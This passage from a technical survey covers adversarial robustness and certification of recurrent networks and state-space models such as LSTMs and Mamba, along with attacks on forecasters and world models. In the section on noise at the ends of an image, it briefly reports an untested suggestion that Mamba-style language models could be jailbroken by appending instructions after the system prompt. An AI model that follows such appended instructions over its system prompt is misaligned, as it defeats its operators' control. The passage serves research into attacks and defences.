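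The total error depends on how later steps carry these errors forward. Suppose the gap between the lines adds an error of 0.01 at each step, and each later step multiplies that error by a constant factor. After 100 steps, the total error is 0.1 for a factor of 0.9, 1 for a factor of 1, and about 1,400 for a factor of 1.1. In practice the total can be larger, because errors at one step widen the intervals at the next, and the lines fit wider intervals less closely. For the rectifier on the interval from −1 to 1, the gap is 0.5, and it shrinks in proportion to the interval. For tanh, halving a narrow interval reduces the gap to about a quarter of its size.

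Comparing separate bounds on two scores adds another error. If the scores are x + 1 and x, the first is always higher by 1. But when x can vary by more than 0.5 in either direction, the lower bound on the first score falls below the upper bound on the second, and the proof fails. Bounding the difference between the scores directly avoids this error.

Ko and colleagues tested networks on images of handwritten digits, each divided into 4, 7 or 14 slices that the network read one at a time. The table gives average results for networks with 32 units when the attacker may change every pixel by up to the same limit. The CLEVER estimate is the margin divided by the sum of the largest gradients found at sampled points near the input.

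| Network | Steps | Certified radius | CLEVER estimate | Size of attack found | Attack divided by certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 0.019 | 0.083 | 0.256 | 13 |
| Basic | 7 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.242 | 19 |
| Basic | 14 | 0.008 | 0.093 | 0.289 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.020 | 0.077 | 0.255 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.017 | 0.092 | 0.264 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.315 | 32 |

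The image has the same pixels however many slices it is cut into, so the attacker can make the same changes in every row. As the number of steps rose from 4 to 14, the certified radius fell by half or more, but the attacks needed slightly larger changes. The most likely explanation is that the bounds became looser, although the attacks may also have become less effective on longer sequences.

The CLEVER estimates look more realistic, but they don't guarantee that smaller perturbations leave the class unchanged. When Ko and colleagues instead limited the sum of the absolute pixel changes in each slice, the average estimate for a 14-step basic network with 64 units was 2.60, while successful attacks averaged 2.11. For at least some images, therefore, an attack succeeded with a perturbation smaller than the estimate.

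### Certified radii at separate positions

Ko and colleagues also certified changes to one element at a time. In one experiment, an LSTM recognised digits from pen strokes, where each element gives the pen's displacement from its previous position. Later elements tended to have larger certified radii than earlier ones. Ko and colleagues explain that a change to an early displacement shifts all the points after it, while a change to a late one affects little of the shape. In a drawn "4", the radii were small near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second.

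This order is the reverse of what a fading gradient would produce, but loose bounds could explain it. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) also found smaller radii for early elements on sliced digit images, with both their own verifier and the earlier one. They attribute this to approximation errors, which pass through more steps when the altered element comes early.

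A small certified radius can therefore reflect either a sensitive element or a loose proof. A large radius shows that the network is insensitive to small changes in that element, as with the first point of a drawn "1", which had a relatively large radius despite its position. Where the radius is small, comparing it with the smallest attack found at the same position would help to separate the two explanations.

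For an LSTM that classified questions by the type of answer they require, the words with the smallest radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in one about a location. Replacing a word usually moves its embedding much further than these radii allow, so such certificates rarely cover the word-replacement attacks of 2016. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) addresses these attacks by certifying LSTMs against edits such as synonym substitution and word duplication.

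### Tighter planes and speech commands

PROVER, a verifier by Ryou and colleagues, fits planes to the products in an LSTM cell faster than the 2019 method does. For the lower bound, it samples 100 points and uses linear programming to find the plane that lies closest below the surface at those points. The plane may still rise above the surface between samples, so PROVER computes the largest gap by which it does so exactly and lowers the plane by that amount.

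The tightest plane for each product does not always give the best proof for the whole network. PROVER therefore computes five valid planes for each product and takes their weighted average, which is also valid. It chooses the weights by gradient descent to maximize the lower bound on the difference between two scores. In a small example with one LSTM cell, the tightest single planes gave a lower bound of −0.11. The weighted planes raised it to 0.01, which completes the proof.

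The number of steps still mattered more than the number of hidden units. When the attacker could change every pixel by 0.01, PROVER certified 91% of correctly classified digit images for a 32-unit LSTM with 4 steps, but only 63% with 7 steps. With 4 steps and 128 units, it certified 95%.

PROVER was the first verifier to certify speech classifiers that start from raw sound. It also had to bound the calculations that turn sound into acoustic features, including squares and logarithms. On recordings of spoken digits, replacing its linear bounds for these operations with plain intervals reduced the certified share from 70% to 20% at a perturbation level of −80 dB, where the largest change is 1/10,000 of the recording's peak.

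The harder test used Google's Speech Commands, recordings of single words from a vocabulary of 35. The classifier had two LSTM layers of 50 units and was 80% accurate. PROVER certified 75% of correctly classified recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB, or about 60% and 37% of all recordings. At −100 dB, the largest change is 1/100,000 of the peak. This is less than the smallest step a 16-bit recording can store, so an attacker who had to save the altered sound in that format could not make such a change. The speech attacks of 2018 used changes more than a thousand times larger.

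### Certificates for many altered elements

Du, Ji and colleagues (2021) instead used zonotopes in *Cert-RNN*. A zonotope describes a set of possible states as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown number between −1 and 1. If the same unknown affects two units, the zonotope records that they move together, which separate intervals would lose. The verifier carries this set through the network and adds new unknowns wherever it approximates a nonlinear function.

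In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) report that Cert-RNN was more precise and faster than POPQORN, but they criticise both for concentrating on attacks that change one element. A correct certificate for one element can give almost no protection when several change. In the one-number network with w = 1, for example, an attacker who can change all 100 elements needs to change each by only a hundredth as much as an attacker who can change just one.

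Zhang and colleagues made a clearer advance in training networks to be certifiable under attacks on many elements than in verification itself. They call their method the first certified defence against such attacks, which is too strong a claim for verification alone. POPQORN's bound already sums over all elements, and Ko and colleagues and Ryou and colleagues both reported results with every element altered.

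The verifier describes the possible states as the overlap of a zonotope and a box, which is smaller than either. For one 32-unit LSTM that classified film reviews, this raised the certified share from 6.8% to 14.8% with almost no change in running time. Training adds a penalty based on the worst loss within the verified set. In the following results, a 32-unit LSTM classifies film reviews, and the attacker may change every coordinate of every word embedding by up to 0.03. The adaptive attack tries many combinations of attack methods and settings.

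| Training method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 0.4% | 30.3% |
| On examples from projected gradient descent | 76.0% | 0.7% | 46.9% |
| With POPQORN's bounds | 74.8% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| With Cert-RNN | 74.6% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| With RNN-Guard | 73.9% | 65.3% | 56.8% |

The ordinary network's certified accuracy was only 0.4%, but it still classified 30.3% of reviews correctly under the adaptive attack. Part of this gap comes from loose bounds, which can leave a review uncertified even when no attack on it would succeed. Training with RNN-Guard raises certified accuracy so much because it changes the network in ways that make it easier to certify.

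However, the last row contains a contradiction. Certified accuracy should never exceed accuracy under attack, because a certificate covers every attack of the permitted size. The discrepancy was even larger for a basic 32-unit network that detected toxic comments, with 76.4% certified accuracy and 36.6% accuracy under attack. Either the attack exceeded the certified limit, the tests used different inputs, or some of the certificates are invalid. The improvement over the other training methods appears in both columns, but the certified percentages are unreliable until someone explains the difference.

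### Splitting the loosest intervals

Later verifiers tighten the approximation itself. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) chooses the two planes that bound each LSTM product by minimising both the volume and the surface area of the solid between them.

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* starts from POPQORN's bounds and splits the problem into cases when those bounds fail to prove that the class is unchanged. If the input to a rectifier may be negative or positive, the verifier handles the two cases separately. The rectifier is exactly linear in each case, so the gap between its upper and lower linear bounds disappears. For tanh, the verifier chooses the split point that leaves the smallest area between the bounding lines. It certifies the class only if the proof succeeds in every case.

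Each further split can double the number of cases, so the verifier splits only a few units. It ranks units by their estimated contribution to the score, keeps the top five whose intervals include zero, and splits the earliest first, because tightening the intervals at an early step also tightens those at later steps. A network with 128 units and 32 steps has 4,096 combinations of unit and step, so five splits leave most of the looseness in the intervals.

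The tests raised the permitted change in increments of 0.001 until the original bounds failed, then used splitting to try to complete the proof. For tanh networks with 64 units that read small colour photographs, splitting completed the proof for 30 of 50 images with 8 steps, 15 with 12, 11 with 24 and 4 with 32. For LSTMs with 32 units, it did so for 18 of 50 with 4 steps and 8 of 50 with 7. These counts measure how often splitting extends a certificate slightly, not the share of images certified at a fixed radius.

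### Bounding the gain of the whole network

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) present RNN-SDP, a method that bounds the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can enlarge the difference between any two inputs. If the outputs are class scores, the class cannot change while the total Euclidean size of the perturbation stays below m/(√2 L), where m is the margin. Because the method doesn't follow intervals around one particular input, one calculation gives a certified radius for every sequence of a given length.

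The proof relies on the limited slope of the activation function. For tanh, if the sum inside a unit changes by Δa and its output changes by Δh, then

Δh(Δh − Δa) ≤ 0

because Δh always lies between 0 and Δa. The method writes this inequality for every unit at every step and gives each a non-negative weight. It then searches for weights that prove the smallest possible L. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that requires a certain matrix to have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign. The matrix grows with sequence length. With 32 units and 100 steps, it has more than 3,000 rows.

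Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks to predict the water levels in a simulated system of three connected tanks. To check the bounds, they used gradient ascent to search for the pair of inputs with the largest gain. For one-step sequences, the bound was less than 1% above the largest gain found. The gap rose to about 30% for long sequences, up to 100 steps, and then stayed there. Ten million random pairs gave much smaller gains, especially for long sequences, so random testing would have made the networks look more robust than they were.

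The networks were an easy case for long sequences because training kept the spectral norm of the recurrent matrix below 1. This made them contracting, so both real perturbations and approximation errors faded. The worst pair of 100-step inputs that the search found differed only near the end. The gap may not stay as small as 30% in networks that amplify changes.

The calculation also covers changes to the initial state, which many other methods treat as fixed. The networks were most sensitive to these changes on short sequences. Such changes matter in control systems that restart the network often, but an attacker who controls only the input can't make them.

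### How large the certified networks are

The next table gives the sizes and running times of some of these tests. The times come from different hardware and tasks, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Source | Network | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | LSTM | 4 | 4 hours for 1,000 images on 16 GPUs |
| Ko and colleagues | LSTM | 14 | 1 day for 1,000 images on 16 GPUs |
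| Ryou and colleagues | LSTM, 32 units | 7 | 32 seconds per image |
| Zhang and colleagues | LSTM, 32 units | one per word | 74 seconds for about 4,800 film reviews |

In a comparison on changes to the first of seven slices, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, while PROVER took 348 seconds with weighted planes and 65 seconds with single ones.

Training for certificates takes more computation than checking them. One pass through the film reviews took Zhang and colleagues 9 seconds with ordinary training, about an hour with RNN-Guard and four hours with Cert-RNN. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, a pass with RNN-Guard took almost 13 hours. Cert-RNN ran out of time or memory on several of the networks.

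Ryou and colleagues verified the largest network in these tests, a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units, or roughly 2 million parameters. It read at most six seconds of data in half-second windows. The 32-unit LSTMs of Zhang and colleagues had about 10,000 parameters. By comparison, the contracting language model from the previous section has 7 billion. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be extremely hard to extend certified defences even to BERT, a 2018 transformer with 110 million parameters.

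## 2021 to 2026: state-space models and the weight of the last inputs

A state-space model (SSM) is a recurrent layer whose update is linear in the state. Parallel hardware can compute such a recurrence for a whole sequence at once, which makes SSMs attractive for long inputs. The best-known ones are S4, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, and Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, write both in a form that amounts to this:

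h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + u_t

y_t = c_t(h_t)

Here A_t is the transition matrix, u_t is what the element x_t adds to the state, and c_t maps the state to the layer's output y_t. S4 uses the same A at every step. In Mamba, A_t, u_t and c_t all depend on x_t. A complete model stacks several such layers, with nonlinear functions between them.

In most current SSMs, A_t is diagonal. Each coordinate of the state, also called a channel, has its own multiplier a_t and does not mix with the others inside the layer. The per-step Jacobian is A_t, so the Jacobian product for one channel is a product of numbers, a_T a_(T-1) ... a_(s+1). The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix equals its spectral radius, so multipliers below 1 in magnitude rule out temporary growth within the layer. The state also cannot saturate, because the multiplier does not depend on it.

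Mamba computes the multiplier as exp(−λΔ_t), where λ is a positive rate learned for each channel and Δ_t is a positive step size computed from x_t. A small Δ_t keeps the old content and a large one discards it, so the multiplier acts much like an LSTM's forget gate. An attacker can therefore alter the multipliers by changing the input. The next section examines this attack.

### The exponential decay theorem

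Wang and colleagues proved in January 2025 that the effect of an input element on a later output of such a layer decays exponentially with distance. They assume that the inputs come from a closed, bounded set, that A_t, u_t and c_t change smoothly with the input, and that every multiplier lies strictly between 0 and 1. Let a be the largest value that any multiplier can take. Under these assumptions a is below 1, and there is a constant K such that, for every s < t,

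|∂y_t/∂x_s| ≤ K a^(t−s)

One can prove this one channel at a time:

1. The element x_s enters the layer only at step s, through a_s and u_s. Its effect on the state there is ∂h_s/∂x_s = (∂a_s/∂x_s) h_(s-1) + ∂u_s/∂x_s.
2. If u_t never exceeds M in size, the state never exceeds M(1 + a + a² + ...) = M/(1 − a).
3. If the two derivatives in step 1 never exceed D, the effect on h_s is at most D(1 + M/(1 − a)).
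4. Each later step multiplies this effect by at most a, which leaves at most a^(t−s) of it at step t.
5. The output function multiplies the result by a bounded factor, and adding up the channels gives K.

The decay can still be very slow. Over 1,023 steps, a multiplier of 0.9 leaves almost nothing, but 0.999 leaves 36% and 0.9999 leaves 90%. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, so an early element that adds a lot to the state can outweigh later ones that add little. The theorem therefore does not prove that the beginning of a sequence has little influence on a trained SSM.

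*Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) gives a more precise condition for Mamba. The effect of the input at step s on step t is at most a constant times exp(−λ(Δ_(s+1) + ... + Δ_t)), where λ is the slowest rate of any channel and Δ is the step size. This bound decays exponentially with distance if the sum of the step sizes grows in proportion to distance. With λ = 1 and every Δ equal to 0.1, the exponential factor falls to about 0.00005 after 100 steps. If the network holds Δ at 0.001, which Horbatko calls freezing time, the factor is still about 0.9.

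Measurements suggest that trained Mamba models give more weight to recent elements. In Mamba language models of several sizes, Wang and colleagues found that the logarithm of the derivative fell roughly linearly with distance, before and during training. They also hid false statements, such as "The capital of France is Madrid", in long documents and asked about them. A 7-billion-parameter Mamba model retrieved statements near the end more reliably than those near the beginning. Mistral-7B, a Transformer, did about equally well at every position. Transformers compare elements directly instead of passing them through a state.

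### What stacking layers changes

Horbatko extends the bound to a stack of N layers. If the effect in each layer decays at least as fast as e^(−cℓ) over a distance of ℓ steps, the effect through the stack is at most a constant times

(1 + ℓ)^(N−1) e^(−cℓ)

The slowest layer determines c. The polynomial factor appears because an effect can cover part of the distance in each layer, and the number of ways to divide the distance grows with ℓ.

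The table shows the size of this factor for identical linear layers, each with the update h_t = 0.9h_(t-1) + 0.1x_t and its state as output:

| Steps before the end | 0 | 10 | 26 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.000003 |
| Two layers | 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| Four layers | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.0005 |

With four layers, the most influential element shifts from the last one to one 26 or 27 steps earlier. Each layer is diagonal, but the combined state of all layers evolves under a non-normal matrix, like B in the earlier example. The effects of all elements still add up to at most 1 at every depth, so in this example stacking layers does not help an attacker who can change the whole sequence. Real SSMs also have skip connections, which let the last element bypass the layers.

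Depth helps SSMs use long contexts, up to a point. Wang and colleagues trained Mamba language models with 16 to 72 layers. With contexts of 8,192 elements, deeper models did better until the gains levelled off, but with 2,048 elements, models with more than 48 layers did worse than the 16-layer model.

They attribute this limit to over-smoothing, in which the representations of different elements become too similar. Under further assumptions, they prove that the largest difference between two states is at most 1 − a_min^(T−1) times the largest difference between what the elements add, where a_min is the smallest multiplier. But for a_min = 0.9 and T = 2,048, that factor is less than 10^−93 below 1, so the theorem hardly restricts anything. Their measurements are better evidence of over-smoothing. In a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters, the representations became more alike in deeper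 layers, and did so faster than in a Transformer of the same size.

### Noise at the two ends of an image

To test how position affects robustness, Wang and colleagues trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. They fed in each image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, row by row from the top. Each classifier predicted the class from its output at an extra position after the last pixel. At test time, the researchers replaced some pixels with Gaussian noise.

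They compared Mamba with H3, an earlier SSM, with RWKV, whose update has the same general form, and with a Transformer. The table gives the share of images that each classified correctly:

| Pixels replaced | Mamba | H3 | RWKV | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.674 | 0.654 | 0.474 | 0.580 |
| First 32 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.466 | 0.447 |
| 32 in the middle | 0.515 | 0.603 | 0.405 | 0.498 |
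| Last 10 | 0.348 | 0.629 | 0.194 | 0.571 |
| Last 32 | 0.126 | 0.569 | 0.150 | 0.535 |
| First 256 | 0.597 | 0.639 | 0.448 | 0.263 |
| Last 256 | 0.099 | 0.394 | 0.107 | 0.249 |

Noise in the last 32 pixels, the bottom row of the image, reduced Mamba's accuracy almost to the 0.1 expected from guessing. The noise probably pushed the final output far from the values that the classifier had learned to interpret. Losing the information in that row cannot explain the drop, since the Transformer still reached an accuracy of 0.535 without it.

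The results for the first 32 pixels are evidence that Mamba, H3 and RWKV are insensitive to them. Accuracy barely changed when noise altered these pixels by large amounts, and the test did not rely on gradients. A small derivative alone would not show insensitivity, as the latching neuron of 1994 illustrates. The LSTM audio models with vanishing input gradients were not tested with large changes like these. Random noise is a weak way to find damaging inputs, though, and the figures are averages, so carefully chosen values for the first 32 pixels might still change some predictions.

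Wang and colleagues also tried to steer the classifier toward a chosen class, such as "horse", by copying the first or last 256 or 480 pixels of a horse image into images of other classes. With the SSMs, copying the last pixels made the classifier predict "horse" far more often than copying the first ones. With the Transformer, it made little difference which end they replaced. Copying fewer than 256 pixels rarely worked, so steering the prediction to a chosen class was much harder than disrupting it.

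Distance from the end only partly explains the accuracy losses. Replacing 32 pixels in the middle lowered Mamba's accuracy by 16 percentage points. At least 480 pixels follow them, so the network retained some information for that long. The middle of a photograph usually shows the object, while the top row is often background. H3 also favours recent elements, but noise in the last row lowered its accuracy by only 8.5 points, compared with 55 for Mamba. Exponential decay limits the influence of early elements but does not determine how fragile the network is to late ones.

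Wang and colleagues read the output at the end of the sequence to expose the bias towards recent elements. They acknowledge that averaging over all positions, or reading the output in the middle, is generally more robust.

They also suggest that SSM language models may be especially easy to jailbreak, since an attacker can append instructions after the system prompt, but they did not test this. They argue that fine-tuning may not help because the bias is present for any weights. However, the theorem allows multipliers so close to 1 that the decay hardly matters over the length of a prompt.

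### Fixing one channel at one and another at zero

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called polarization, which fixes one channel's multiplier at 1 and another's at 0, while the rest are learned. The channel at 1 keeps a running total of everything it receives, so the decay theorem no longer applies. The channel at 0 holds only the current input, which counteracts over-smoothing.

They tested the remedy on associative recall. The network reads a list of key–value pairs and then has to give the value that belongs to each queried key. All test sequences had 1,024 elements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

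| Fixed channels | Layers | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 98.4 | 81.8 | 36.0 |
| None | 4 | 99.2 | 82.1 | 33.5 |
| One | 2 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
| Zero | 2 | 98.4 | 81.4 | 36.6 |
| Zero | 4 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 52.2 |
| Both | 2 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 54.7 |
| Both | 4 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 81.6 |

The channel at 1 improved recall even with two layers, while the channel at 0 helped only with four layers. The best network had both channels and four layers. The comparison did not include a four-layer network with only the channel at 1, so it is unclear how much the channel at 0 contributed to that result.

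Better recall does not imply better robustness. The running total behaves like the one-number network with w = 1, in which changes of ε to every element add up to εT. The remedy also does not reduce the weight of the last elements, and the channel at 0 responds only to them. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the noise test on polarized networks.

### Decay slower than exponential

Horbatko's Sessa design replaces the single chain of updates with attention, which takes a weighted average of earlier positions and computes the weights from their content. The core of a layer is

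s_t = f_t + γ_t (α_(t,0) s_0 + ... + α_(t,t-1) s_(t-1))

Here f_t is an ordinary attention output computed from the input elements, the attention weights α sum to 1, and γ_t lies between −1 and 1. An effect has to pass through every step in an SSM, but in Sessa it can also reach any later position directly, so many paths connect one position to a later one.

Horbatko proves that the influence of f decays no faster than a power of the distance in one explicit case, where attention is uniform and γ is constant and positive. For γ = 0.5, the effect of the first value of f after ℓ steps is about 0.56/√ℓ, which is 0.056 after 100 steps and 0.018 after 1,000. The one-number network with w = 0.99 retains 0.37 and 0.00004 at the same distances, so the power law preserves more influence only over long distances. For attention spread out but not exactly uniform, Horbatko proves an upper bound of the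 same form if γ is small enough.

The combined effect stays bounded as the sequence grows, despite the slow decay, because each new position spreads its attention over more predecessors. If every value of f changes by at most ε and the attention weights stay fixed, the output moves by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 2ε for γ = 0.5. Spreading attention this way also favours early positions: after 1,000 steps, the first value of f has about 25 times the effect of one halfway through. A real attack could also change the attention weights, which this bound does not cover.

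The theoretical comparison with Mamba assumes that Mamba does not freeze time over the relevant stretch. Horbatko also proves that weights exist with which deep Sessa networks retain an element's influence without decay, but the construction may use a different network for each sequence length and position. Horbatko reports that, in experiments with matched architectures and training budgets, Sessa did best on long-context tasks and remained competitive on short ones. Sessa's computation grows with the square of the sequence length, so it loses the main efficiency advantage of an SSM.

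### When a longer window makes forecasts easier to attack

The decay theorem needs multipliers below 1, and some SSMs have no such limit. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, studied Spacetime, a forecasting model whose transition matrices are not diagonal. The form of these matrices lets the model exactly represent an autoregressive process, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier ones. An encoder reads a window of ℓ past values, and a decoder then forecasts by feeding its own predictions back into its state.

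Without the nonlinear functions, the effect of value j in the window on forecast i is, after a change of letters,

q F^i (D^(ℓ−1−j) R + D^(ℓ−2−j) R A + ... + R A^(ℓ−1−j)) b

Here A is the encoder's transition matrix, D is the decoder's while it reads the window, and F is the decoder's while it forecasts. The vectors q and b and the matrix R stay fixed. In each term, the exponents of D and A add up to the distance from value j to the end of the window. If A or D has a spectral radius above 1, the bounds on the worst forecasting error can grow exponentially with ℓ, and the oldest values may have the most influence. For example, a radius of 1.05 gives a factor of about 60 over an 84-hour window, the length that Anand and Pappas used to forecast electricity demand. If F has a radius above 1, errors grow with the forecasting horizon instead.

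Anand and Pappas's experiment supports this explanation less well than the formula does. They trained separate linear predictors with different window lengths on a noisy sine wave, and the error under attack rose as the window grew. But the encoders had spectral radii between 0.87 and 0.93, so their powers were shrinking, and the paper does not report the spectral radius of D. The experiment therefore does not show that an unstable transition matrix caused the error to rise.

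Stability can also conflict with the task. A sine wave neither grows nor fades, so a linear model needs eigenvalues of magnitude 1 to continue it indefinitely. When Anand and Pappas varied the horizon, training brought the spectral radius of F to between 0.998 and 1.003.

Their results on real data also show that testing with a gradient attack alone can make a vulnerable forecaster look almost invulnerable. On a series of daily births in the United States, a gradient attack raised the average error only from 379.1 to 379.5. An attack that used neither gradients nor the model itself raised it to 922. This second attack exploits the model's nearly linear response by rescaling the input as far as the detector of suspicious errors allows.

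### Attacks early in an episode

Early changes can also do more harm than late ones when a network controls something. A world model is a network that learns how its surroundings respond to actions and uses this to choose actions. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four versions of Dreamer, a world model that updates a recurrent state from camera images. This part of Dreamer is called a "recurrent state-space model", but its update is nonlinear.

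On four simulated control tasks, they compared attacks on all frames, on half of the episode and on every second, fourth or sixth frame. One attack changed pixels so as to drive the state inferred from the current image away from the state predicted from the past. The table averages the scores of the four agents over several limits on the pixel change, on a scale where 1 is the full score:

| Frames changed | This attack | Random noise |
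|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| First half | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Second half | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Every second | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Every fourth | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two halves to the recurrent state, which early attacks corrupt, so that the errors influence decisions after the attack has stopped. This is possible, but the comparison does not isolate that effect, because a wrong early action also leaves the robot in a worse position, and it loses reward while it recovers. The sparse attacks suggest that the state recovers quickly, since three clean frames between attacked ones prevented almost all the damage. Replacing the corrupted state with a clean one halfway through the episode, without moving the robot, would separate the two effects.

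### Mamba and a Transformer on financial data

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, compared a six-layer Mamba with a Transformer. Both predicted the five-day return of large American stocks from 60 days of data. The table gives the mean squared error under random noise and under the fast gradient sign method:

| Change to the inputs | Mamba | Transformer |
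|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.0037 | about 0.0018 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.0325 | 0.0019 |
| Gradient sign, limit 0.01 | 0.0028 | 0.0019 |
| Gradient sign, limit 0.1 | 0.0314 | 0.0034 |

The stronger noise moved Mamba's predicted returns by roughly 18 percentage points, while the Transformer's error hardly changed. Roy and colleagues warn against ranking the models by robustness, because neither had any predictive skill. The models' R², the share of the variation in returns that a model explains, was about −0.008, slightly worse than always predicting the average. A model can get that score with predictions that barely depend on its inputs, and noise would then barely change them. They also withdrew an earlier suggestion that spreading information over many channels makes Mamba more robust. The perturbations covered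 all 60 days at once, so they do not show whether Mamba's errors came mainly from the most recent days.

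## 2024 to 2026: inputs that change the Jacobians themselves

In a selective state-space model such as Mamba, each input element sets the multiplier that the layer applies to its stored state. The decay theorem in the previous section sets an upper bound on these multipliers, but an attacker can still choose any value below it. Altering one element can therefore change the influence of all earlier elements, as it can through an LSTM's forget gate.

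### The derivative of a selective update

A selective layer with a single channel has the update

h_t = a(x_t) h_(t-1) + b(x_t) x_t

where a(x_t) is the multiplier and b(x_t) sets how much of the new element enters the state. A change to x_s affects the state at step s through both terms, and each later step multiplies the result by its own a:

∂h_T/∂x_s = a(x_T) a(x_(T-1)) ... a(x_(s+1)) [a'(x_s) h_(s-1) + b(x_s) + b'(x_s) x_s]

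The last two terms in the brackets are the element's direct effect. The first term is proportional to h_(s-1), the state the layer has stored from x_1 to x_(s-1). If that state is 100 and the slope of a is −0.1, the first term is −10, which outweighs a direct effect of 1.

The derivative with respect to any element before x_s includes the multiplier a(x_s) as a factor. If an attacker replaces an element whose multiplier is 0.99 with one whose multiplier is 0.5, the influence of every earlier element falls by about half.

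In a single layer, the later multipliers don't depend on the state, so a similar formula is exact for changes of any size. If x_s becomes x′, the term in brackets becomes

[a(x′) − a(x_s)] h_(s-1) + b(x′) x′ − b(x_s) x_s

In a stack of layers, the changed output also alters the multipliers of the layers above, and the formula is no longer exact.

### Erasure and amplification

An attacker who wants to erase the state needs elements with small multipliers. Six elements with a = 0.1 multiply the earlier state by 0.1⁶, so a stored value of 1,000 becomes 0.001, and later steps can only shrink it further. The derivatives with respect to all earlier elements also become a million times smaller, so a sensitivity test on the original sequence would not detect this attack.

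Real layers have many channels, and some are harder to erase than others. At each element, Mamba multiplies a channel's content by exp(−λΔ), where λ is the channel's rate and Δ is the step size. When Δ is about 2.3, a channel with λ = 1 keeps 10% of its content after one element, while a channel with λ = 0.1 keeps 79% after one element and 25% after six.

An attacker who wants to amplify a change instead uses the first term in the brackets. If b(x_t)x_t is always 1 and small changes to every element raise the multiplier from 0.99 to 0.991, the state settles at 111 instead of 100. Zucchet and Orvieto described this as sensitivity to the weights, which an attacker who changes only the input can exploit in a selective network but not in one with fixed transitions. The contraction bound still applies, but its factor L now includes the size of the stored state, so the bound on the total effect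 can grow as 1/(1 − a)² instead of 1/(1 − a), where a is the largest multiplier.

Mamba partly prevents this by linking the two terms of the update. In the simplest case, the new input's multiplier b equals 1 − a, where a is the old state's multiplier, so the state is a weighted average of the inputs and never exceeds the largest of them. If all inputs are 1, the state settles at 1 for every a below 1. Erasure is still possible because a small a replaces the old state with the new input.

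### Adversarial training of state-space models

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, looked for amplification in practice using adversarial training, which trains a network to classify examples correctly after an attack has altered them. Of the models they studied, S4, DSS and S5 apply the same transition at every step, Mega combines a moving average with attention, and Mamba is selective, meaning its transitions depend on the input.

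The table gives the accuracy of four-layer networks on small colour photographs, each read as 1,024 pixels. The attacker could change every colour value by up to 0.031. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for the original and the altered image.

| | S4 | DSS | S5 | Mega | Mamba |
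|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 78.8% | 76.0% | 70.3% | 79.1% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary training, AutoAttack | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Projected gradient training, no attack | 64.7% | 64.9% | 53.9% | 72.5% | 58.7% |
| Projected gradient training, AutoAttack | 30.9% | 31.7% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 33.1% |
| TRADES, no attack | 63.9% | 65.1% | 57.7% | 71.0% | 60.9% |
| TRADES, AutoAttack | 30.6% | 32.6% | 26.6% | 37.5% | 29.9% |

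Selectivity made little consistent difference here. After projected gradient training, Mamba had the highest accuracy of the five models under AutoAttack, but after TRADES it came fourth, less than one point behind S4.

Projected gradient training failed on handwritten digits. Every model classified more than 99.8% of images correctly under the attack used in training, but less than 1% under AutoAttack. S4 classified only 53% of unaltered digits correctly. A network that does better on attacked images than on unaltered ones has probably learned to infer the class from the perturbation. TRADES worked better, with 81% to 89% accuracy under AutoAttack for S4, DSS and S5, 53% for Mamba and 11% for Mega. Mamba was weaker than the three plain models with fixed transitions, but Mega's transition is fixed too, so selectivity cannot be the only cause of weakness.

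Qi and colleagues explain their results with upper and lower bounds on the expected squared change in the output. Both bounds sum products of transition eigenvalues over the sequence, with the largest eigenvalues in the upper bound and the smallest in the lower one. They argue that a fixed transition imposes a minimum error that adversarial training cannot remove. But this minimum depends on the weights, which training changes, and it is zero for any perturbation with zero mean.

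For Mamba, they argue that the upper bound can become almost infinite as Δ approaches 0, because the formula for the input term divides by Δ. For one channel, that formula is

b = [(1 − e^(−λΔ)) / (λΔ)] × ΔB

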